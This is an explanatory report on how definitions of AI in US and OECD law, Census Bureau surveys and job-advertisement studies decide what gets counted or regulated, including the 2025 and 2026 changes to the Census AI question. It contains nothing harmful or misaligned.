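# How definitions of AI in statistics, law and procurement decide what gets monitored

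## What a definition of AI has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or writing a program. In machine learning, the most common method today, a training procedure adjusts a program until its outputs fit the data, so developers do not write out the rules it follows. Expert systems, an older method, apply rules that specialists have written by hand. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text and generates language, and often code or images.

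No feature of the code or hardware separates AI from other software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has worked on the question since 2018. Its *What is AI?* describes a continuum of features with "no clear red line". Governments still have to draw a line because they count, regulate and buy AI.

A statistical office that asks firms whether they use AI needs a definition so that it can add up their answers. The person answering is usually a manager with little time and no engineering background, so the wording has to be short and familiar. It also has to stay the same from year to year, because changing the question causes a series break, after which new figures can't be compared with earlier ones. A legislature needs a definition to settle who has duties and who can be fined. The people who apply a legal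 definition to themselves have lawyers and often have a reason to conclude that it doesn't cover them, and they must be able to tell in advance whether it does. A government buyer needs a definition to set out what a supplier must disclose or refrain from doing, and that definition has to cover embedded AI, meaning AI functions inside products sold for another purpose.

A survey respondent may not think of a word processor with a built-in text generator as AI, and a statistician can accept that if next year's respondents think the same way. A law on automated hiring has no reason to cover the product. But a ministry whose staff type confidential drafts into it will want the supplier to declare it, so no single definition would suit all three.

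### Six kinds of line

| Kind of definition | What puts something inside it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technique-based | The method of construction | A law applies to every program built with machine learning or expert systems. |
| Keyword-based | Certain words in a text, or example words offered to a respondent | An analyst counts a vacancy as an AI job if the advertisement contains "neural network". |
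| Comparison with humans | Likeness to human thought or behaviour | A strategy applies to machines that do work for which people need intelligence. |
| Use-based | The purpose, whatever the technique | A city rule applies to any tool that scores job applicants, from a spreadsheet to an LLM. |
| Compute threshold | An amount of computation, usually the total for training | A law applies to every model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. |
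| Capability-based | Results in tests | A licence rule applies to every model that can break into a test network unaided. |

Compute thresholds are normally measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, so the threshold is easy to apply early, but computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. A capability threshold directly addresses what people are worried about, but somebody must design the tests, run them and defend the pass mark. Keywords are easy to apply to millions of documents, but their use changes with fashion. A briefing for a task force of the Colorado General Assembly repeats a computer scientists' joke that the same work is called "AI" in front of executives and "machine learning" among colleagues.

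Defining AI by its use has the advantage of covering harm from old methods. In 2020 British regulators replaced cancelled school examinations with an algorithm that derived grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, points out that the algorithm used decades-old statistical methods but drew the same complaints of bias and opacity as complex AI, and that senior officials resigned. A definition limited to modern machine learning would have excluded the algorithm.

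### Catching too much and too little

Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that don't need regulating to achieve the rule's objective, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that should be covered (Schuett, 2019, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*). Both faults depend on the definition's purpose, so the same wording can be over-inclusive in a licensing law and about right in a budget survey.

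Two measures from information retrieval quantify these faults. Precision is the share of programs caught by a definition that the agency wanted to catch, and recall is the share of programs the agency wanted to catch that the definition does catch. Suppose 1,000 programs are in use and an agency wants to watch the 10 most capable. A rule covering all machine learning catches 400 programs, including those 10. A rule with a strict compute threshold catches 6 programs, all of them among the 10.

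- Machine learning rule: precision 10/400 = 2.5%; recall 10/10 = 100%.
- Compute rule: precision 6/6 = 100%; recall 6/10 = 60%.

Under the machine learning rule, the makers of 390 programs file unnecessary paperwork, which the agency has to read. If each file takes an analyst a day, the agency spends 390 days on these programs and 10 on the highly capable ones. If it has time for only 20 files, picked at random, it will find an average of 0.5 of the 10 highly capable programs, and about six times in ten it will find none. So the most capable systems can go unmonitored even when a definition with perfect recall puts them all in the register.

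The compute rule takes six days, none of them wasted, but it misses four programs, and the agency's files have no record of them. A definition that covers too much gives 390 makers a grievance, and they have a trade association to press it. Nobody complains about missed programs until something goes wrong, so an agency that listens to complaints will tend to narrow its definition. Counting how many programs a rule classifies correctly would not help either, because a rule that caught nothing would be right about 990 programs in 1,000.

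The figures will change over time. Suppose that a year later five more programs reach the same level of capability, but better methods have allowed their makers to train them with less computation than the threshold. With its wording unchanged, the rule still catches 6 programs, now out of 15, so its recall has fallen from 60% to 40%.

This is one form of definitional drift, a change in what counts as AI. Drift can also happen when a legislature or statistical office rewrites its definition, or when officials reinterpret the existing wording. If an agency announces that a spreadsheet formula is not an "automated decision system", thousands of spreadsheets immediately fall outside its jurisdiction.

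Technical progress affects survey answers by changing what respondents consider AI. The OECD gives the example of optical character recognition, software that turns a scanned page into text. Most people once thought of it as AI and no longer do, though it still uses textbook AI methods. A firm using the same software throughout could have answered "yes" to a question about AI some years ago and "no" today.

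### Section 238(g)

AI first received a definition in US federal statute on 13 August 2018, in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual laws that set policy for the armed forces. Section 238(g) of the act has five limbs, and a system that fits any one of them counts as AI:

1. a system that works in changing and unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves with data;
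2. a system, in software, hardware or some other form, for tasks that take human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system meant to "think or act like a human", with neural networks and cognitive architectures (programs modelled on the structure of the mind) as examples;
4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, meant to approximate a cognitive task;
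5. a system meant to "act rationally", such as a robot or a software agent that perceives, plans, reasons, learns, communicates and decides in order to reach its goals.

The list mixes comparison with humans, technique and general function. Schuett traces much of it to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or behaving and whether they measure it against human performance or an ideal of rationality. Congress in effect enacted most of the definitions the textbook surveys, joined by "or".

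The definition of AI in section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act was written only for that section, which set up a senior post for AI in the Defense Department. The same section told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition within a year, and in January 2019 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still reported that no official US government definition existed. Dalton's commentary on the statute, *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, explains that a broad definition suited the section's purpose because the department was planning over decades and wanted a common vocabulary, wide oversight for the new official and room to fund many kinds of project. Over-inclusion does little harm for such purposes, although it does invite "AI washing", the relabelling of ordinary software as AI to win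 money or prestige.

The definition became a problem when others borrowed it, and federal agencies now apply it well outside defence. Dalton notes that it sets no threshold for how much human oversight is "significant" or how closely a system must approximate a cognitive task. Read literally, the first part covers a household thermostat, which operates in unpredictable weather without supervision. A spam filter qualifies because it learns from data, and an LLM qualifies under several parts. Officials can't use the definition to distinguish between the three.

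### The OECD definition

The other widely copied definition comes from the AI principles that OECD member countries adopted in May 2019. It describes an "AI system" as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by humans. It adds that these systems have varying levels of autonomy. It does not mention human intelligence or any technique.

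The OECD Council revised the definition on 8 November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. In the new version, an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, and its objectives may be "explicit or implicit". Systems may differ in adaptiveness after deployment as well as in autonomy. The revision also added "content" to the list of outputs.

The OECD explained each change at the time. It dropped "human-defined" because nobody directly programs the objectives of a system like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. It added adaptiveness to cover products such as voice recognition that keeps adjusting to its user. "Physical" replaced "real" because virtual environments are real too. The OECD says that the old list of outputs technically already covered text, images and video, and that adding "content" only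 makes this clear.

Critics doubt that the revision made the line any clearer. In a chapter of *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), the machine learning researcher Margaret Mitchell points out that the definition covers traditional weather forecasting programs, which hardly anyone calls AI. These programs are built on the equations of physics, but they take inputs and produce predictions that influence what farmers do. She also argues that the word "infers" excludes rule-based programs that everyone calls AI, because they only follow instructions.

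In the explanatory memorandum to its revised definition of AI, the OECD (2024) says that inference also includes building a model from data or human knowledge, so the definition covers hand-built rule systems. The OECD adds that users may need extra criteria to narrow the definition for a particular setting. A country that copies the definition without the memorandum therefore leaves its scope open to argument.

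Lawmakers usually copy an existing definition of AI. The EU took most of the OECD's revised wording for its AI Act. The US Congress had already put the 2019 version, with additions, into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and according to Adams and colleagues, six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump between 2023 and 2025 used that act's definition. A Senate bill that also defines autonomous weapons takes a term from the 2020 act by citing the section. Congress has not updated the act to match the OECD's revision, so definitions based on both versions are in force, and the act's definition still doesn't mention generating content. Nathan Walker, another contributor to the handbook, thinks the act covers generative AI anyway, because prediction underlies generation, but he wants Congress to say so.

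For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents. They traced most definitions in regulation and standards to two sources, the OECD's work and Russell and Norvig. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, and 43 of an AI model. They propose using "model" for the trained parameters and their architecture, and "system" for the model plus everything around it, such as the interface. The OECD text defines the system, whereas a compute threshold applies to a model, so two rules aimed at the same product can apply to different things.

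### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) tested whether the people who write AI policy mean the same thing by "AI" as the people who build it. They surveyed 98 AI researchers in May 2019 and 86 in July, recruiting mainly through mailing lists. They also examined 40 English-language policy documents published by governments, companies and non-governmental organisations from 2017 to 2019, and sorted all the definitions by Russell and Norvig's scheme.

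Researchers who were shown six technologies and given no definition of AI largely agreed on which ones qualified. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was considered AI by 93%, automated number-plate readers by 80% and software that compares police booking photographs by 74%. Only 11% considered an infrared camera AI, and nobody considered binoculars AI. They were more divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% considered AI. Earlier work by members of the survey team had found that municipal employees did not regard plate readers or photograph comparison software as AI at all. An official who held that view would leave both off a list of a city's AI systems.

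Researchers and policy documents also defined AI differently. Of the 18 researchers who wrote a definition, 72% described ideal or rational performance, such as achieving a specified goal, while 57% of the definitions in policy documents compared machines with people. The word "human" appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the policy documents. Fifteen of the 40 documents (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining it.

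Eighteen written definitions is a small sample, and the two people coding them initially agreed on only 56%. The second survey provides stronger evidence because it asked researchers directly; 65% preferred an example definition of the ideal type, and 66% chose that type as the most important. The policy sample consists mostly of ethics guidelines and similar papers, so it shows how organisations talked about AI more than how statutes define it.

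Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with humans would lead regulators to focus on hypothetical machines instead of products already in use, so they recommended the OECD's 2019 definition. That worry is weaker now that products on sale can converse, plan and write software. To many readers in 2019, a phrase such as "human-like communication" described a distant prospect, but the same phrase now covers services people can subscribe to.

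### Whether a law should say "AI" at all

Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set the scope of a regulation. He begins with six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from EU and US legal principles and from good drafting practice. It should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. It should also be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable with the information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

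In his assessment, existing definitions of AI clearly satisfy only the last requirement. They are over-inclusive because a program that plays games also pursues goals but doesn't need regulation. Some are also under-inclusive. A definition that requires a system to achieve its goals excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that car is dangerous. The definitions are also vague because they explain "intelligence" with words that are no easier to define.

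He proposes that lawmakers name the risk they want to reduce and then define its causes by technique, application or capability. By his own scoring, none of these works alone, so he combines them. His sample rule covers facial recognition for law enforcement that is based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition can remove systems from the rule but cannot add any, so recall can only stay the same or fall. A police force could avoid the sample rule by buying a facial recognition system trained without labels.

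Schuett answers the objection that courts cope with vague words all the time by arguing that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is extremely vague, and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve it. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) gives him some support. It scored proposals from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Brazil and judged none appropriate for regulation. It found that each jurisdiction had at least one definition that covered work unrelated to AI; the EU's 2021 proposal, for example, covered all of mathematical optimisation. However, the paper's test assumes a clear boundary between AI and other software, which the OECD says does not exist.

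O'Shaughnessy, by contrast, would start with a broad legal definition and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or a harm is specific to complex algorithms. The legislature would keep wording that rarely needs amendment, and agencies would write the precise rules, since they can move faster and talk to the firms concerned. The OECD adds that a definition shared by many governments lets their rules work together. A broad definition also makes the clearest cases easy, since a company that sells an LLM can tell without legal advice that it is covered.

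Simple systems then become the difficult cases. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017, and one city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. According to O'Shaughnessy, by the end of its eighteen-month term the task force had narrowed its aim from addressing the city's use of such systems to defining which ones should be subject to oversight.

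His approach also needs agencies with the power to do the narrowing, and in the United States that power has shrunk since he wrote. Under the Chevron doctrine, courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, in the Loper Bright case, and Adams and colleagues conclude that Congress now has to get its definitions right in the statute itself. Congress can still explicitly assign the task to an agency, but if it only writes a vague definition of AI, courts no longer have to accept the agency's reading of it.

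## The US Census question on business use of AI

When a statistical office defines AI for a survey, each respondent interprets the definition on their own and the office counts the answer. No court settles doubtful cases. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It changed the question in November 2025 and again in October 2026. The first change raised the reported share of firms using AI from about 10% to about 17%, though the firms had hardly changed.

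The survey grew out of one that the bureau set up to follow small businesses through the coronavirus pandemic. Its sample of about 1.2 million non-farm employers is split into six panels. A different panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each firm receives it once every twelve weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate over one recent twelve-week cycle at around 10%. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, the answers go into the statistics unedited, so a firm that uses AI without realising it is counted as a non-user.

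### "In producing goods or services"

The original question asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It gave four examples in brackets: machine learning, natural language processing (software that handles human language), virtual agents and voice recognition. Firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". In October 2023, the Census Bureau added a note that defines AI as systems that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". The note, which appears in the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire, also gives a longer list of examples, including predictive analytics and data analytics.

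The wording therefore combines a comparison with humans, a list of keywords and a restriction by use, and the restriction by use had the largest effect on the count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, reports that the bureau chose this conservative framing to capture significant use. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives drafting emails as an example of the simple tasks the question left out.

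Under this question, a furniture maker with machine vision on its cutting line counted as using AI, but a competitor that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements and chase unpaid invoices did not. Firms that sell services had more trouble making this distinction. An accountant who uses an LLM to check a client's tax return is using it to produce a service, but an accountant who uses it on the firm's own books is not.

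### The change of November 2025

The Census Bureau originally planned to keep this core question unchanged and ask about other uses only in a supplement, a set of extra questions added for a limited period. It had run one AI supplement from December 2023 to February 2024 and was preparing a second. It put the new questions through two rounds of cognitive testing, in which interviewers ask people how they understand a question and arrive at their answer. The testing ended on 20 June 2025.

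The Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), sent to the White House budget office, lists the changes that followed but not what the participants said. The bureau extended the supplement beyond production and added questions on employees' own use of AI. It also replaced a question that had combined applications with technologies, hoping to make the concepts clearer and the answers better. This change suggests participants had trouble separating a technique, such as machine learning, from a purpose, such as marketing.

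The core question also changed, to ask about a business's use of AI "in any of its business functions". The new wording was already in the questionnaire dated 23 July 2025, and the bureau began collecting answers to it on 17 November. The question kept the same four examples and two-week period.

The result appears in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), an analysis by the economist Alexander Bick and four co-authors for the St. Louis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. Reported use had climbed gradually to about 10% under the old question and stood at 17% as soon as the new one came in. The bureau started a new series and left the old figures unchanged, which was the honest choice because no single factor converts one series into the other. Allen compared industries and found that the increase ranged from 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points) to 159% in manufacturing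 (7.5 points). This is probably because consultants and lawyers mostly use AI in the services they sell, which the old question already counted, while manufacturers use it more in the office than on the factory floor.

### Eurostat's eight technologies

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. The survey has never restricted its AI question to production. It lists eight AI technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and natural language generation, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any business purpose. It also asks what they use the technologies for, so economists can calculate both a broad rate of use and a rate for production alone.

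The St. Louis Fed analysis used European rates of AI use for any purpose and in production to estimate how much the old US question had missed. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production. The most common use is marketing and sales (35%), followed by organising business processes (31%) and accounting (23%). On average across the countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production, and countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other.

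In the first quarter of 2025 about 7% of American firms reported using AI in production. The EU average was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. If the relationship between production use and use for any purpose is the same in America as in Europe, 34% of American firms use AI for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands.

The new question produced half that. The shortfall is larger if the calculation starts from October 2025, when production use had reached 10%. The European relation implied that the new wording would raise the rate to 45.4%, about four and a half times as high, but it rose to only 1.7 times its earlier level.

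One possible explanation is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the paper finds that leaving them out of the American data makes little difference. It gives more weight to the form of the question. A manager may answer no to one general question about "AI" but recognise the firm's software in a list of eight technologies. The two American supplements support this explanation. The first asked about a wider set of technologies and the second about a wider set of functions, and both found higher rates than the core question.

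Another reason, Allen suggests, is that respondents who knew the old question may have kept reading the new one as asking about substantial use. The bureau renews its sample every year, so those respondents gradually leave, and their departure could explain some of the rise in 2026.

The 34% estimate also depends on American firms dividing their AI use between production and other functions as European firms do. In the second supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that production was among the functions where American firms were least likely to use AI, which fits the European pattern. But the bureau's list of functions differs from Eurostat's, so the proportions can't be compared directly. The 34% figure is stronger evidence that the old question missed a lot of AI use than it is of the true rate.

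### Why 18%, 41% and 78% can all describe late 2025

Allen compares the BTOS with two other American surveys from the same months. All three measure "AI adoption", but their results differ by a factor of more than four.

| | Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone at the firm | Individual workers | Senior executives |
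| What counts | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Generative AI used for the respondent's own job | Any of seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation with LLMs |
| Responses | About 20,000 per round | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,032 |
| What the result is a share of | Firms, each counted once | Workers | Firms, each counted by its number of employees |
| Result | 18% | 41% | 78% |

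Weighting alone can produce gaps of this size, even when every figure is correct. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and one has 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it. The share of firms using AI is 10%. The large firm employs 910 of the 1,000 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 91%. Only 455 workers use AI themselves, so the share of workers using AI is 45.5%.

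Employment in the real economy is distributed similarly. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but account for only 27% of employment, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and account for 56% of employment. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. Allen concludes that the surveys probably disagree mainly because they use different samples and units of analysis.

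The bureau's data suggest that weighting accounts for less of the gap with the executives' survey than this implies. The 18% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rises to 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS and the executives' survey. The other 46 must come from differences in the list of technologies, who answers and which firms take part. Even before weighting, 69% of the firms in the executives' survey counted as users.

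If 41% of workers use generative AI, as the workers' survey found, the share who work at a firm where somebody uses it should be well above 41%, since few firms have every employee using it. Yet when the bureau asked firms whether their employees used AI for work tasks, the firms that said yes accounted for only 41% of employment. The two surveys cover slightly different workers, but the figures are still suspiciously close. Either workers overstate their use or the people filling in the bureau's form don't know about all of it. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of the bureau's respondents chose "do not know" on the core question.

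Allen recommends using the BTOS to estimate the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the workers' survey to estimate the share of the labour force that uses generative AI at work, and the executives' survey as an upper bound on access to AI tools. This advice is sensible, provided "adopted" means what BTOS respondents take it to mean.

### Conclusions that rested on the old wording

For about two years, worker surveys showed 35% to 40% of Americans using AI on the job, while the BTOS showed 5% to 7% of firms using it. Several early papers took the low figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through firms, and asked why workers were adopting it faster than their employers and what this meant for productivity. According to St. Louis Fed research, the disconnect was mostly illusory. The wording of the BTOS question also explained Europe's apparent lead in firm surveys, which existed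 even though worker surveys showed higher adoption in the United States.

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management used the old series to chart a fall in AI use among firms with 250 or more employees, from around 14% to 12% over the summer. The software developer Simon Willison has since redrawn the chart with newer data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In his version, AI use among firms of this size was around 30% in February 2026 under the new question and 40.7% in early October.

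The new figures are compatible with the chart, since large firms may have cut back on AI in production that summer while using more of it in marketing and finance. But the chart's title referred to the "AI adoption rate", which the old question did not measure. The fall also came only in the last few months of a chart that began in 2023, and it was smaller or absent in the six other size classes. Allen calculates that the old series for all firms rose 68% in the year to September 2025, with some slowing in the second quarter. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend to the old series and found that its slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He estimated the turning point from the data, so the date is exploratory.

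Conclusions about small firms also need revising. Under the old wording, adoption was highest among the largest firms (250 or more employees) and the smallest (one to four). That pattern fits the idea that AI helps very small businesses compete with large ones. Under the new wording, the smallest firms no longer stood out at the end of 2025, and adoption rose more clearly with size.

Low adoption is still used to explain missing productivity gains, even after the change in the question's wording. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026), an April 2026 presentation by a Census Bureau official, describes adoption as "still low – but growing" and calls the sparse evidence on productivity unsurprising "given limited adoption". *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany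 and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. These results suggest that light use, rather than low adoption, explains why productivity has barely moved, and that a higher adoption rate alone would not change much.

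The finding that AI has had little effect on jobs rests on both supplements, which Tabarrok (2026) compares in *AI and Employment*. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms said AI had increased their total employment, 2.6% said it had decreased it and 94.6% reported no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. By then the bureau was asking the question of firms that used AI in any function, including those that used it only to write advertisements. Such firms have little reason to change their headcount, so including them could obscure a larger effect among heavy users.

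### Wider coverage, shorter memory

The new question lets the bureau measure AI use in marketing, finance and administration, and brings its figures somewhat closer in scope to Eurostat's. It also breaks the series. The old series ends in early October 2025 and the new one begins with the two weeks from 3 November, so no fortnight has figures from both.

The old and new series cannot be compared to tell whether adoption has sped up, because the old one measures something narrower. In its last full year, the old series rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the new series rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. That is a rise of 7.3 points, or 42%, in less than eleven months, which is faster than the old series in percentage points but slower in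 percentage terms.

Asking both questions for a period would have limited the damage. If the bureau had put the old question to a random half of one panel and the new question to the other half, with about 10,000 answers to each, it could have measured the 7-point difference to within roughly one point. Repeating this for a few rounds would have given usable conversion factors for the larger industries. Continuing to ask a fraction of the sample the old question would have preserved the trend data at little cost.

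The change was worth making even without an overlap between the old and new series. The old series was consistent, but many readers mistook it for a measure of AI use in general, and continuing it for two more years would have prolonged that mistake. Historians of the period after ChatGPT's release will still find a gap in the main American record at a time when adoption was rising quickly.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

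The new wording lasted eleven months. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers federal communications, reports and policy documents and leaves existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

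The renaming of AI also applied to statistical questionnaires. Since 19 October the BTOS has asked whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder in brackets that this used to be called AI. The full question, which Willison reproduces, no longer lists machine learning and voice recognition as examples. It instead lists uses such as data analysis, generative tools for marketing or coding, customer service agents, forecasting, and computer vision for quality control. The range of uses the question covers, which the bureau changed in November 2025 while keeping the examples, stayed the same this time.

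The new name has had little effect on the headline figure so far. Kent Applied gives 24.6% just before the change, 24.2% for the first two weeks after it, and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, all within the survey's ordinary fluctuation. However, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). In ordinary usage, superintelligence means something far beyond current office software, so a manager could reasonably hesitate. The additional "do not know" answers may have come from firms that would otherwise have said no, or from firms that use AI, with normal growth in use offsetting the lost "yes" answers. The headline percentage can't show which.

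Payment records, which don't depend on how anyone understands the term "AI" or what the government calls the technology, give a much higher figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. They also leave out free tools and AI bundled into other software.

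### One yes for every kind of AI

A dental practice whose telephone system recognises spoken menu choices could answer yes to the question used until October 2026, and so could a bank with thousands of LLM agents writing its software. Each would count as one firm. The old wording covered too few uses of AI and too many technologies, and the 2025 reform addressed only the uses.

The yes-or-no question also doesn't measure upgrades. A firm that replaces its 2023 chatbot with a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) counts as an AI user both before and after. The national rate rises as firms start using any AI, but it will level off as it approaches 100%, however much the systems improve.

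The developers of frontier models are even harder to identify in the survey. If a dozen of them were in the sample, they would make up 0.001% of its 1.2 million firms. The law that authorises the survey also requires the bureau to use responses only for statistics and forbids it to publish them in a way that identifies a business. A regulator therefore could not use the survey to find the most capable systems, even if every developer answered truthfully.

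The supplements give a better idea of what firms mean when they answer yes. The first, which the Census Bureau (2024) released in March 2024, asked firms which types of AI they used. The second, which ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, covered 15 business functions and drew about 117,000 responses. It also asked separately about generative AI, giving examples that included ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Product names are easier to recognise than "natural language processing", though one name can cover several generations of model with very different abilities.

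Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Where workers used generative AI, the most common task by far was writing or editing (85%). Two thirds of users said that AI only assisted employees with their tasks. Among firms that had handed tasks over to AI, 71% said they had handed over only a small number.

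That last question comes closest to measuring what the systems can do, because a firm whose AI takes over many tasks probably has a capable system. But the answer depends on what the respondent counts as a task and as a small number. The bureau had told the budget office that one new item would cover AI techniques, but the July 2025 questionnaire contains no list of them. A researcher can learn from the answers that a firm uses AI in customer service, but not whether the system is an old telephone menu or an autonomous agent. The questionnaire also does not cover how much the firm spends on AI, which models it uses or what they may do without a person's approval. Allen notes that it also omits the volume of text that firms buy from LLM providers. He thinks heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could matter more to the economics of AI than the number of firms using it.

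In September 2026 the bureau proposed to repeat the supplement with minor changes and to make three AI questions permanent, as summarised in Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The questions would cover generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees and its effect on new employees. The bureau is also considering publishing supplement data more than once a year. A regular figure for generative AI would at least separate LLMs and image generators from voice recognition and older forecasting software.

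The proposal could miss some AI use, however, because the bureau would save respondents time by showing the three questions only to firms that had already reported using AI. In the second supplement, it also asked firms that had answered no whether their employees used AI, and found use that the core question had missed. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. Part of that gap may arise because the question about employees covered six months and the core question two weeks. Under the proposed order, the rate for generative AI could never exceed the rate for AI as a whole, and a firm whose manager answers no while the staff write with ChatGPT every day would not be counted in either.

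## Counting AI jobs by keyword and occupation code

Economists can use job advertisements to look for AI in a firm without asking a manager whether the firm uses it. A company that wants to build its own speech recognition system usually has to hire someone who knows how, and its advertisement lists the skills it wants. Economists have counted these skills in American advertisements dating back to 2010, long before the Census Bureau's first BTOS question on AI. The counts depend on which words economists search for, and employers' vocabulary has changed a great deal since the release of ChatGPT.

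### From advertisement to percentage

The usual method has four steps:

1. A data company collects advertisements from job boards and employers' websites and removes duplicates.
2. Its software compares each text with a catalogue of skills and tags the advertisement with those it matches.
3. A researcher decides which skills in the catalogue are AI skills, and how many of them an advertisement must contain to count as an AI job.
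4. The researcher divides the number of AI jobs by the number of all advertisements in the same period.

Many American studies use data from Burning Glass Technologies, now part of the labour analytics firm Lightcast. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company gathered vacancies from about 40,000 websites and tagged them with several thousand standard skills. The paper also notes that online advertisements overrepresent technical and professional work, so AI jobs probably make up a larger share of online advertisements than of all vacancies.

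In the third step, researchers often require only one match. *Complement or substitute?* (2024) analysed nearly 10 million American advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and counted an advertisement as an AI role if it listed at least one skill from Lightcast's "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" category. The OECD's *Demand for AI Skills in Jobs* (2021), which covers Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, breaks its count down by the number of keywords, so readers can see how much the count depends on the minimum required.

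The fourth step matters because the total number of advertisements also changes. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) counted 783 Australian vacancies in 2012 that contained at least one of five core AI skills, and 13,399 in 2019. That is 17 times as many, but their share of all advertisements rose only about tenfold, from 0.13% to just over 1.3%, because the database held far more advertisements in total by 2019.

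A fall in total vacancies can raise the AI share. Acemoglu and colleagues found that Burning Glass vacancies tracked official American figures well except for a dip between 2015 and 2017, when AI vacancies also took off. If the dip was mostly in non-AI jobs, it raised the AI share a little, but it could not explain growth of several hundred per cent.

### Fixed lists, clusters and skills that appear together

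Acemoglu and colleagues used a fixed list of 33 skills for their main results. The list includes both general terms, such as "machine learning" and "image recognition", and software packages, such as Keras and XGBoost. They also built a broad measure from four of Burning Glass's ready-made skill groups (machine learning, AI, natural language processing and data science), but gave this measure less weight because it might include IT work unrelated to AI.

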